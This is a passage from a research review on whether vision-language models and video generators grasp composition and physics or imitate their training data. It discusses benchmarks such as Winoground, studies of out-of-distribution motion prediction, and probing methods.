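The first term is how likely the sentence is without the picture. The second is the pointwise mutual information that an ideal contrastive model learns, and it measures only what the picture adds. Suppose a photograph of a shopping cart stuck in a tree favours "the shopping cart is in the tree" by four to one, while ordinary language favours "the tree is in the shopping cart" by eight to one. The captioner then gives the wrong caption twice the probability of the right one, even though it has extracted the right evidence from the image. An ideal contrastive model would score the right caption higher. Real contrastive models fail for a different reason. Training hardly rewards them for learning the part of the second term that depends on word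 order.

On SugarCrepe's swaps, the captioner scored 84.0 per cent and the matched contrastive model 63.2. A much larger contrastive model reached only 68.6. Tschannen and colleagues call the SugarCrepe results strong evidence that captioning teaches abilities that contrastive training misses. They are much better evidence than the ARO results, but the benchmark is balanced against only two text-only programs, and a captioner trained on a billion web captions may have picked up preferences that neither program shares. Pairs like Winoground's control for such preferences more thoroughly. The first term in the formula is the same for both images, so any change in the model's preference when the image changes must come from the second term.

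Tschannen and colleagues also trained a version that, for three quarters of the examples, had to predict every word of the caption at once from the image, without using earlier words. This improved its visual features for most other tasks but did not raise its score on the swaps, which was 83.1 per cent.

CLIP's codes may still contain the information that its answers lack. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to the comparison between image and text. Anudeep and Poddar also cite work in which a simple trained map recovered from CLIP's codes which attribute belonged to which object. If so, a probe can recover the arrangement of a scene even though the model doesn't use it to answer, as Tan and colleagues found with drag in their simulated robot.

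### Where current models stand

Scores on paired tests have risen a lot since 2022. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports a group score of 66.0 on Winoground, a record for open-source systems, compared with 14.5 for the best model in the original study. Since a model that cannot see the images scores zero, this is real progress in relating sentences to pictures. However, part of the grammar comes from outside the network, because the system breaks each caption down into a graph of who does what to whom and uses the graph over several rounds of questions to the model.

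Models bind colours to objects more easily than they do relations. ColorSwap, a paired test in which two objects exchange colours, is scored the same way as Winoground. SigLIP-SO400M, the best of the five contrastive models that Anudeep and Poddar examined, passed the text test on 67.3 per cent of ColorSwap's examples and 37.3 per cent of Winoground's. Results for counting and for physical properties such as material are uneven. In IntPhys-X, for example, Gemini-4 Argon scored lower on rendered clips than on filmed ones.

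Models can still answer many questions in popular benchmarks without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of each question and sampled eight answers. They were right 66.7 per cent of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2 per cent of the time on MMMU, which is supposed to require expert knowledge. Some questions gave away the answer in their wording or options, and others asked for facts that a language model can recall without the image.

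Careful question design can prevent models from answering from the text alone. On the reference questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 5 and 9 per cent without the image. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 8.7 to 45.7 per cent when given the image. GPT-5 mini scored 46.3 per cent, so the questions were hard even with the image.

A blind score shows how much of a benchmark can be answered without the images, but a model that can see them may use them to reach the same answers. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent with the images and 67 per cent without them. At least 23 points depended on the images. The other 67 could have come from the images or from shortcuts, and we can't tell from the two scores how many came from each.

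A model's description of an image doesn't establish that the model used the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models often describe images they never received, and that these descriptions look no different from their descriptions of real ones. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised their accuracy without images, which suggests that they had learned patterns in particular datasets and perhaps some of the test items. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore labels an answer as a likely mirage by comparing what the model writes with and without the picture. This comparison is indirect, because a model that happens to guess correctly without the picture should give the same answer when it answers correctly from the picture. Changing the picture so that the right answer changes is more reliable, and Wen and colleagues did the equivalent with sound by shifting and swapping soundtracks.

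### Learning a plural from pictures

The evidence so far fits the sceptical reading quite well, but one careful experiment is evidence against it. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) asked whether a model can learn from pictures alone that a new noun is plural, and then use it grammatically. Text normally shows that a noun is plural. "Dogs" ends in an s and appears next to "are" and "these", so a model could get the verb right by remembering which words it has seen together.

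They removed all of these clues. They added two new words, which they write as "wug" and "wugs", to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text. Each word was a single list of numbers with no spelling. The lists started from random values that favored neither singular nor plural. The captions were identical except for the new word, such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". Only the pictures, which showed either one imaginary creature or two, distinguished singular from plural. During training, the researchers adjusted only the two lists.

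The test used no pictures. The model had to prefer "the tiny wug jumps" to "the tiny wug jump", and the reverse for "wugs". Harder versions put up to three nouns of the opposite number before the verb, as in "the tiny wug near the cars jumps". The smaller model, with two billion parameters, chose the right verb 74.4 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. It did better with real nouns and worse as distracting nouns were added. It scored 67.4 per cent with a different creature and 69.5 per cent with plain pink blobs, so the result doesn't depend on one set of drawings.

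Studdiford and Misra then examined how the model represents words internally. Its existing singular and plural nouns occupy different regions. During training, the word paired with one creature moved towards the singular region, and the other word moved towards the plural region. Both moved about twice as far as new words that the model learned from informative sentences without pictures.

The researchers also tested whether the model used this information in the same way for words learned from pictures and words learned from text. Before adding the new words, they had used real nouns to find internal changes that switch a verb between singular and plural. The same changes worked on the new nouns, and their effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.65). The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.36 to 0.22, on a scale where the choice of method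 alone shifted the effect by about 1.7. Any general difference is therefore fairly small, although one of the four methods worked less well for picture-taught words in some repeat runs.

This is good evidence of abstraction in the relevant sense. The model had never seen that noun with that verb, but it linked a visual fact to a verb form through an internal variable for number. In terms of the four tests, number is readable, the model uses it, and it transfers to new words.

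Qwen3-VL had already learned from ordinary captions that pictures of two dogs go with "dogs", and from ordinary text that "dogs" goes with "jump". The training only had to connect the new word to this knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that the pictures taught the model what number is. The model learned the abstraction from co-occurrence, and the experiment shows that the result is more flexible than a list of word pairs. Number is also an easy case, since it is visible in a single image and English marks it in nearly every sentence. Captions rarely mention mass or stiffness, and grammar never requires them to. The study covers only two fairly small models from one family, and only English.

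### Drawing who does what to whom

Image generators that use CLIP's text network to process prompts can inherit this weakness. If the network's code barely records word order, the part of the system that draws the image gets little information about it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested that this was why DALL-E often failed to draw the relations its prompts described, a result Conwell and Ullman published in 2022. They also noted that Google's Imagen, which processes prompts with a network trained only on language, did better on tests of this kind. The comparison is at most weak evidence, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

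Models can also fail because of what is usual in their training images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention that DALL-E, when given the prompt "a disabled woman leading a meeting", drew the disabled person in the audience and someone else in charge. When asked for a blonde woman leading a meeting, it drew her leading it. The two prompts have the same grammar, so an inability to read word order does not explain the difference. This is only one case, but it resembles the red pool table that Lumiere turned green.

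How researchers score such prompts therefore matters a great deal. Three image generators could each average 50 per cent on "a dog pulling a man on a sledge" and "a man pulling a dog on a sledge" for different reasons. One always draws the more common scene, the dog pulling the man, so it gets every image right for that prompt and none for the other. Another ignores the word order and picks one of the two scenes at random. A third follows the wording half the time and otherwise draws something unrelated. Requiring a correct image for both prompts separates the first generator from the others, because it never passes and they each pass a quarter of the time. To separate the second from the third, researchers have to count how many errors show the roles reversed.

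A generator may reverse a scene because it misread the sentence or because it cannot draw the rarer arrangement. Giving it a rough sketch of the layout along with the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg shifted Stable Diffusion's internal layout and showed that the model uses it when drawing. If a generator draws the man in front of the sledge when given the sketch, but not from the words alone, the fault lies in how it turns a sentence into an arrangement of objects.

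Even a generator that passes every such pair might have learned very little physics. To draw a man pulling a sledge, it has to put him in the right place, make him lean the right way and draw the rope taut, which it can do without having learned how hard he must pull or what would happen if the rope broke.

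## Failures on physics outside the training data

Only the companies that build commercial video generators know what footage went into them, so it is hard to say whether a test clip is new to a model. Some of the earlier tests used unusual content, such as withheld materials in the damping study or rendered clips for sound matching, but the models' original training may have included something similar. The cleanest tests therefore use a video predictor trained from scratch on simulated physics. The researchers know every speed, size and colour in the training data and can choose test values that it lacks. A predictor that receives only frames also can't succeed just by following a text prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) suggests that a prompted model may show an apple falling because it is following the prompt.

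These predictors continue a video from its first frames, so they stay within one modality. Like them, many models that generate sound from video learn by removing noise and are rewarded in training only for matching recorded examples. If such training doesn't teach a model to extend a simple rule of motion to a new speed, it may well not teach one to extend a rule about pitch to a new wall thickness. Generating sound may also be harder than predicting frames. A frame predictor can copy a ball's colour and shape from its input, whereas a sound generator has to produce a kind of signal it didn't receive, from footage that may not show what determines the sound.

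### Balls in a simulated world

Kang, Yue and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls in a head-on elastic collision, and a ball that moves sideways while falling under gravity. They gave a diffusion model the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and had it generate the rest. They then located the balls in the generated frames by colour and compared their speeds with those in the simulation.

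In training, the balls moved at 1 to 4 units per second and had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units. The out-of-distribution tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii outside the training range, or both. To test new combinations of familiar objects, Kang and colleagues used a more complex simulated world where balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and they kept ten for testing.

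| Test | What is new | Result for the largest model tested with the most data |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (constant speed) | Only the exact values | Speed error of 0.012 |
| Out-of-distribution (constant speed) | Speed, size or both | Speed error of 0.427 |
| Recombined | The combination of objects | 10% of videos look physically wrong |

The result on familiar cases is almost perfect, since the measuring program has an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos. Both speed errors come from a model with 310 million parameters, and Kang and colleagues saw no improvement outside the training range with a 456-million-parameter model. Scale helped with familiar cases, where the smallest model trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022, but it did not reliably help with new speeds and sizes. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos, a medium-sized model's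 error on these new cases went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. Collisions and falling balls showed the same large gap between familiar and new cases.

More varied training data helped with new combinations. People judged 67 per cent of the videos of unseen combinations to be physically wrong when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the figure was 24 per cent. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add variety rather than just more videos. But each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew tenfold along with the variety. The simpler scenes are better evidence for their advice, because there a hundredfold increase in videos from the same range of speeds and sizes brought no steady improvement on new ones. The judges gave only their first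 impressions of whether a video looked right, so videos they accepted may still have shown the wrong outcome.

The models could combine events as well as objects. One model learned from clips of two balls colliding and separate clips of a red ball bouncing off a wall. It then correctly predicted a collision near the wall, after which the blue ball bounced off the wall. But when the bouncing clips contained no red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision.

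### Imitating the nearest training example

Kang and colleagues infer that, outside the training range, the models imitate the most similar training examples instead of applying a general rule. They call this "case-based" generalisation. To test it, they trained a model only on slow balls (1 to 1.25 units per second) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). Given a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up towards one of the two groups. When the gap between the groups was narrower, most balls kept their speed. In collisions, the model was accurate for combinations of speeds surrounded by the training data, even when the gap was large, but inaccurate for combinations beyond the data's outer edge. So the models can blend training examples as well as copy single clips.

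Another of their experiments shows the failure more clearly. They trained two models on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4. One model received only balls moving right, while the other also received mirror images of the clips, with balls moving left. Suppose the test ball moves right at a speed of 1:

1. The ball moves 0.1 units between frames. If the 128-pixel frame spans the whole 10-unit world, that is about 1.3 pixels.
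2. No force acts on the ball, so it should keep moving by the same amount. Over the remaining 29 frames it should travel 2.9 units.
3. The model without mirror images tends to make slow balls too fast. At 2.5, the slowest speed in its training data, the ball would travel 7.25 units.
4. The model with mirror images sometimes makes a slow ball turn round and move left straight after the third frame.

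Kang and colleagues suggest that the model in the last step matched the slow ball to a mirror-image clip. That clip isn't the closest by velocity alone, since +1 differs by 1.5 from +2.5 but by 3.5 from −2.5. The model may be matching on something else, such as the ball's position, or it may barely detect the direction of such a slow ball. "Nearest example" is therefore a loose description of what happens. But the mirror-image clips all obeyed the law of inertia, and adding them to the training data made the model break that law in a new way, which is hard to explain if the model had learned the law.

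To find out which similarities matter, the researchers tested the model on objects whose attributes matched different training clips. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it a red square, which matched the balls in colour and the squares in shape. The model turned the square into a ball immediately after the input frames. In 1,400 tests of colour against shape, it never kept the shape. Across all the pairs tested, the model tended to keep whichever attribute came first in the order colour, size, velocity, shape, and to change the other to match its training clips. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, for example, it made slow blue balls speed up but never changed a ball's colour. When all the balls were red, so that colour no longer conflicted with speed, the predictions were accurate.

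The order is less strict than it sounds. When the researchers varied size and speed continuously, the model usually preserved both, with a slight bias toward size at the extremes.

The likely explanation is that training penalises large errors in the image. A ball that just fits inside a square covers about 79 per cent of its area, so turning a red square into a red ball changes about 21 per cent of the object's pixels, while turning it into a blue square changes all of them. Kang and colleagues tested this with a ball and a ring, which differ in many more pixels than a ball and a square do. The preference for colour disappeared, and a red ring became a red ball in some videos and a blue ring in others.

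This order probably does not apply to sound generators, whose errors are in the audio. By the same reasoning, their order would depend on how much each property changes the sound. In the earlier example of metal and wood, a generator might therefore keep the sound of the material and get the effect of thickness wrong when there is a conflict.

### Decoder, missing information or missing law?

A model might have learned a physical law and still produce a wrong video, because these generators work on compressed video and the decoder that turns the result back into pixels might distort unusual motion. Kang and colleagues ruled out this explanation fairly convincingly by compressing and restoring the simulator's own clips. The speed error for constant motion rose from 0.0099 to 0.0105. With a compressor from another model, Stable Video Diffusion, it was still only 0.0107 on the out-of-distribution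 clips.

In the simple scenes, the input contains the information the model needs, because three frames show each ball's size and speed. Giving the model the initial state as numbers or text did not improve its predictions for collisions. Outside the training range, the error was slightly higher with numbers and much higher with text. In the busier world, the input might lack information the model needs, because a difference of less than a pixel can decide whether a ball fits through a gap. A wrong prediction there is weak evidence about how well the model has learned physics.

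Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, show that a different design can predict motion outside the training range much more accurately from the same kind of input. They used Kang and colleagues' simulator to build five tasks. Outside the training range, a standard diffusion model's average position error rose from 0.069 to 0.369, while their model's rose only from 0.044 to 0.057. Their model reduces each frame to a set of coordinates and calculates velocity and acceleration from the first three frames. A small network then predicts only changes in the acceleration. The same arithmetic works at any speed. For example, if a ball is at positions 1, 3 and 5, its velocity is 2 and its acceleration is 0, so the next position is 7 unless the network adds a change.

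The frames therefore contained the necessary information, but the researchers had built much of the law of motion into the model. Collisions and bounces are a better test of learning, because the network has to predict the sudden change in motion. On bounces, its error rose from 0.057 to 0.075, while the diffusion model's error rose from 0.064 to 0.243.

People make mistakes in unfamiliar physics too, as the University of Illinois physicists did with the tapped glass. Kang and colleagues point out that scientists needed centuries to formulate Newton's laws, but predicting that a ball will keep moving at its current speed is much easier than discovering them. Kang and colleagues did not ask people to predict the same clips, so their results can't show how much better people would do.

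### Does pretraining on the internet help?

The more serious objection is that a model trained on millions of varied internet videos might learn a more general rule than one trained on a few kinds of coloured ball. Kang and colleagues tested this by taking Stable Video Diffusion, which had already been trained on internet video, and training it further on their constant-speed clips. Its errors were 0.051 on familiar cases and 0.908 outside the training range, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a small model trained from scratch. They attribute these larger errors to the large difference between internet videos and their plain scenes.

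*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a more favourable result with newer models. The researchers adapted six pretrained video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model generated 12 seconds of video from a picture of the lamp, a video of the shaking ceiling with the lamp hidden, and the ceiling's motion as numbers. The researchers trained small added networks on 5,206 simulated clips and left the original weights unchanged. Training rewarded the models for matching the videos and included no separate penalty for breaking physical laws.

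None of the models could produce a normal swing beforehand. Afterwards, the best one, Wan 2.2, had a typical position error of 18.7 mm on unseen cases, less than the width of a pixel. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking midway, the lamp in its output responded correctly in 60 of 63 cases.

The length of the lamp provides a direct test of nearest-example imitation. For small swings, a pendulum of length L has a period of

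T = 2π √(L / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The training lamps had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres, so the longest took about 2.47 seconds per swing. A lamp of 1.76 metres should take 2.66 seconds. A model that imitated the nearest training clip would swing it every 2.47 seconds. Li, Wang and colleagues worked out the length that best fitted each generated motion. For Wan and two other models, that length was beyond the training range on the correct side in every test. A fourth model managed this in at least 33 of 36. Wan's median error was at most 6.3 per cent, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17 per cent off. The models also received a wrong length as a number in these tests, but they took the period from the picture.

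Five of the six models also reproduced a subtler effect after receiving two seconds of a real swing. A pendulum's period increases with the width of its swing, and is 7.1 per cent longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the squared movement in the training clips. The models could have copied the period from the two seconds they were given, so the researchers substituted a swing whose period did not depend on its width, and most of the effect remained.

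Only Wan, however, reproduced the effect from a single picture of a lamp released at a wide angle, and only in three of four runs. Another model, Hunyuan, generated a lamp that stayed frozen at 60 degrees. Given two seconds of earlier motion, Hunyuan made the lamp swing properly, so it had learned the law but could not start from an unfamiliar resting position. Some failures in other benchmarks may have the same cause. Esmati and colleagues likewise found that probes could read physical quantities from video generators' activations on Kang and colleagues' simulated clips, although that doesn't show that the generators use those quantities.

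The pretraining seems to have made the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same clips, and their error on familiar kinds of scene was about half of Wan's. But the lengths fitted to their lamps went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three lamps, the models trained from scratch merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate.

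This is good evidence against imitation of the nearest clip in the new training data. The original training data may still have helped, because the internet has videos of swinging objects of many lengths. The new lengths were also only about 15 per cent outside the training range, while Kang and colleagues' fastest balls were 50 per cent above their training range. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show why Stable Video Diffusion did so badly.

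The adapted models were worse at sudden events. Wan also learned to show a block rocking on a shaking floor, but when the block hit the floor, its rotation slowed by at most 31 per cent of the amount it should have. Impacts matter a great deal for sound, so a video predictor that handles long swings well may still represent little of what a sound generator needs.

### Asking for a different gravity

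Nearest-example imitation also does not describe how some pretrained generators behave without extra training. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave three older models a first frame and a prompt describing, for example, gravity on the Moon or Jupiter, then measured the acceleration in the generated video. If a model imitated the nearest familiar case, requests beyond the usual range should all produce the acceleration at the edge of that range. If it fell back on a default, the accelerations should drift towards a single value, such as Earth's gravity.

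Neither pattern fitted any of the eight combinations of model and physical quantity that had enough usable videos. The random starting noise often affected the result more than the requested value did. In CogVideoX, one noise sample produced an acceleration of about 11.4 m/s² for every requested value from 5 to 15, while another produced about 7.1.

A ball that falls with a steady acceleration of 7.1 m/s² follows the right kind of curve with the wrong constant. The model may have learned the form of the law without linking the strength of gravity to the words in the prompt. The evidence is limited because ten of the eighteen combinations produced no measurable motion, and the simple synthetic scenes may have been too unlike the models' training videos.

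### Predicting real accidents

Real accidents test whether a generator can follow visible evidence to an unusual outcome. For *Dreaming in Distribution* (2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues collected 1,487 clips of falls, spills, cooking mistakes and similar events. They cut each clip at the moment the accident became unavoidable, then had models continue it. In a second condition, a language model given only the footage before the cut added a warning of what was about to go wrong.

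Human reviewers checked a subset of the results. The table shows how often the generated video contained the same event as the real one, among clips where the reviewers could decide.

| Model | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% |

Without a warning, the models usually returned to routine activity. In one clip a person was about to fall backwards at a table, and the model continued the scene as if nothing were wrong. This fits the idea that models imitate common training examples. Wan 2.7's improvement suggests that it could often generate the accident but did not predict it from the footage alone. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the 62.2 per cent figure runs from 46 to 78. Automatic scoring also showed a rise of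 only about one point, although it agreed poorly with human ratings. The warning also reduced the share of Wan-VACE videos that reviewers considered physically realistic, from 21.2 to 7.7 per cent.

Missing information could explain some of these failures. Cosmos 3 Super bases its continuation on only the last fifth of a second of footage, while the people who chose where to cut each video could watch what happened next. Peddi and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean a departure from routine, because they don't know what the models trained on. The models may have trained on many videos of people falling over, since these are popular online.

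### Current models on a physics exam

A model can fail on familiar physics too. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight video generators 40 tasks, from pendulums to melting ice, and collected 1,280 videos. Their benchmark checks whether a physical relationship holds within each video, whereas Physics-IQ compares each video with real footage. For example, a ball launched at 45 degrees from level ground reaches a height of v²/4g and lands at a distance of v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed, gravity or scale of the picture.

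Each video can earn 15 points for showing the required event clearly and consistently, and 85 for the physical measurements. A video below a consistency threshold gets no physics points. The table shows the average scores of four of the models.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos 3 Super | CogVideoX 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 94.1 |
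| Light reflecting from a mirror | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Floating ice melting | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melting | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| All 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 | 18.8 |

The measurements are reasonably trustworthy. Animations that Gao and colleagues made to obey physical laws had an average physics score of 97.5. When ranking pairs of generated videos, the scores agreed with a human reviewer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent agreement between two reviewers.

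Free fall is the most surprising failure. Falling objects must be common in the training data, and every free-fall video passed the consistency check, yet the eight models' average score was only 26.6. Consistency contributed 12 to 15 of those points, so the average physics score was about 14 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Slow-motion footage would not explain the errors, because the test checks whether distance grows with the square of time. Kang and colleagues' small models were nearly perfect on familiar motion, but they were trained on up to 3 million clips of the same simple scenes.

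Tasks with several stages were often harder. *Apple-π* (2026) likewise found that video models have more trouble when the result of one physical law becomes the starting point for another. It also found that they do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

A model could get one of the two ice tasks right without understanding buoyancy. When plain ice floating in fresh water melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level should drop. Floating ice that holds a 50-gram stone displaces an extra 50 cubic centimetres of water to support the stone's weight. Once the stone sinks, it displaces only its own volume, about 20 cubic centimetres if it is 2.5 times as dense as water. A model that always leaves the water level unchanged would therefore do well on the first task and badly on the second. Seedance 2.5 scored 95.6 on the plain ice task. On the stone task,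 all its videos passed the consistency check, but none earned any points for physics.

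## What the tests say about behaviour in new conditions

Seedance 2.5 scored high on plain melting ice but failed once the ice held a stone. Anyone who wants to use such a model needs a measurement that predicts how well it will do in new conditions. Candidates include benchmark accuracy, probe scores, responses to a change in one physical factor, and the similarity between the new conditions and the training data. Researchers do not seem to have compared all four on the same models that predict sound. The closest evidence comes from studies of pushed boxes, language models, planetary orbits and photographs.

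### A clean scene hides the differences

*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) tests whether vision models infer an object's physical properties from video of its motion. In a simulator, a puck hits a box of unknown mass and friction twice, at known speeds, and the model receives video of both slides. A third clip shows the puck approaching at a new speed and stops at the moment of contact. A linear regression on the model's frozen activations then predicts how far the box slides. The box's appearance gives no clue to its mass or friction, so that information has to come from the first two slides. To check that the regression uses it, Mehta and Baviskar replace those slides with another box's, which should make the prediction much less accurate.

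The task has two scenes. The clean scene has a fixed camera and an otherwise empty table. In the varied scene, the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two extra objects change from clip to clip. The results table gives R² for a friction probe in the clean scene and for predicting the slide in both scenes. VC-1, R3M, DINOv2 and the untrained network, which has random weights, process one frame at a time. "Frame differences" are the pixel changes from one frame to the next.

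| What the regression reads | Friction probe, frames averaged | Friction probe, frames joined | Slide, clean scene | Slide, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.904 | – | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Frame differences | 0.963 | – | 0.996 | 0.944 |
| VideoMAE | 0.803 | – | 0.994 | 0.912 |
| Raw pixels | 0.940 | – | 0.996 | 0.861 |
| VC-1 | 0.390 | 0.633 | 0.985 | 0.712 |
| R3M | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.990 | 0.703 |
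| DINOv2 | 0.291 | 0.451 | 0.980 | 0.673 |
| Untrained network | 0.361 | 0.672 | 0.977 | 0.476 |

In the clean scene, the best and worst scores are 0.02 apart. With a fixed camera, the distance a box slides is a distance in the picture, which a regression can recover from raw pixels or random features. In the varied scene, the gap grows to 0.50, and the untrained network does slightly worse than a regression given only the puck's speed, which scores 0.51. Mehta and Baviskar also used each regression to choose a push speed that would move the box a given distance. In the varied scene, the typical error was 4.0 mm with V-JEPA 2 and 19.6 mm with the untrained network, which did about as well as ignoring the box.

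Mehta and Baviskar's claim that "linear probes track none of this" is stronger than their results support. The eight rows' friction probe scores, with frames averaged, have a rank correlation of 0.83 with their results in the varied scene, largely because inputs that carry motion rank near the top on both. The probe is much less useful for choosing between similar models. R3M has twice VC-1's probe score but does no better in the varied scene, and the untrained network outscores DINOv2 on the probe but is far worse at predicting the slide.

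Preprocessing alone can also change the probe scores. When the researchers joined the activations from successive frames instead of averaging them, the untrained network's friction score rose from 0.361 to 0.672, but its slide predictions did not change. For the four networks that process single frames, the rank correlation between probe scores and results on the varied scene is 0.6 when frames are averaged and zero when they are joined. Four networks are a very small sample, but a ranking that depends on one line of preprocessing code is a poor guide to how networks will behave in new conditions.

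The researchers then erased mass from the activations by removing directions until a linear probe could no longer read it, and refitted the slide prediction. For raw pixels, this lowered R² by 0.001 in the clean scene and by 0.350 in the varied one. The likely reason is that raw pixels record the box's position in every frame, so with a fixed camera the regression can get the same information from other directions. When the camera moves between clips, those directions no longer provide enough information. An erasure test can therefore suggest that a variable is unimportant when the regression has only found a substitute for it in the scene.

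A model can succeed even in the varied scene without estimating mass and friction separately. The distance a box slides grows roughly with the square of the impact speed. If a box slid 4 cm after an impact at 0.45 metres per second, the same box should slide about 12.6 cm after one at 0.8, whatever its mass and friction. V-JEPA 2 evidently tracks how far the box slid despite the changing view, which is useful but different from identifying what determined that distance. The varied scene also needed a wider camera view, which made the boxes look smaller and may explain some of the drop in scores.

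Mehta and Baviskar recommend three checks for any benchmark of this kind: measuring how much each physical change alters the true outcome, reporting scores for raw pixels and an untrained network, and running a swap or erasure test before claiming that a model uses a property. Their own older benchmark would have failed the first check, because in 13 of its 20 combinations of task and property, changing the property made no measurable difference to the outcome, so there was nothing for a model to detect. Reporting scores for random soundtracks would similarly make FlatSounds easier to interpret.

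### Internal variables as warning signs

A variable that the model demonstrably uses may be a better guide than a probe, which can mislead. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used both to predict which answers a language model with eight billion parameters would get right. In one task, the model judged whether a price fell between two limits, and the new condition was a different currency format.

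The best method relies on knowing how the model solves the task. It takes an internal variable that helps determine the answer, copies its value from the new prompt into the model's processing of a familiar prompt, and checks whether the output changes as it should. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the method always ranks right answers above wrong ones.

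| Method | Familiar prompts | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Copying the causal variable | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best predictor on familiar prompts but one of the worst after the change. Copying the causal variable gave the best predictions in eight of ten such changes across five tasks. This is the most direct evidence on which measurements still predict behaviour when conditions change, but it concerns text. The method also needs a known mechanism, and nobody has yet worked out how a sound generator computes the pitch of a struck glass.

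A warning sign can be useful even if it doesn't cause the behaviour it predicts. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small networks on tasks where several different rules fit the training data perfectly. They could use each network's attention patterns on familiar data to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data. But when they disabled the parts that produced these patterns, they found that some had made the networks less likely to follow the rule that the patterns predicted.

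### From orbits to forces

Researchers can also test a model on a new task that depends on the same physics. Vafa and colleagues did this with their planetary-orbit network, which they had trained on ten million simulated solar systems and which predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn this relationship, but the network predicted the forces poorly.

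Researchers trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, to find out what law it was following. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

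There is also some evidence that the test predicts performance. Vafa and colleagues applied a version of it to five types of network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They assigned each board position a random label, trained the networks on a few of these labels, and checked whether the networks gave the same answer for move sequences that lead to the same board. Networks that did better on this test were also better at learning three new tasks, such as judging which player has more pieces. Those tasks also depend on the board, so the test was predicting something close to what it measured.

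When the same researchers retrained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had kept the information its original task required. A sound generator might likewise keep only the distinctions that affect typical sounds in its training clips.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure with orbits on how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, initially random, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that the network had learned this only roughly. They then trained new networks on ordinary coordinates with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each network received.

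| Past positions received | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 past positions in an orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, much as Kepler did, while one given only two has to compute how gravity bends the path. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing a model by benchmark accuracy would favour it even if someone later needed a model that could handle a new force.

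The probe result for the two-position network is weaker evidence than 0.999 suggests. Over a short time step Δt, acceleration is approximately

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

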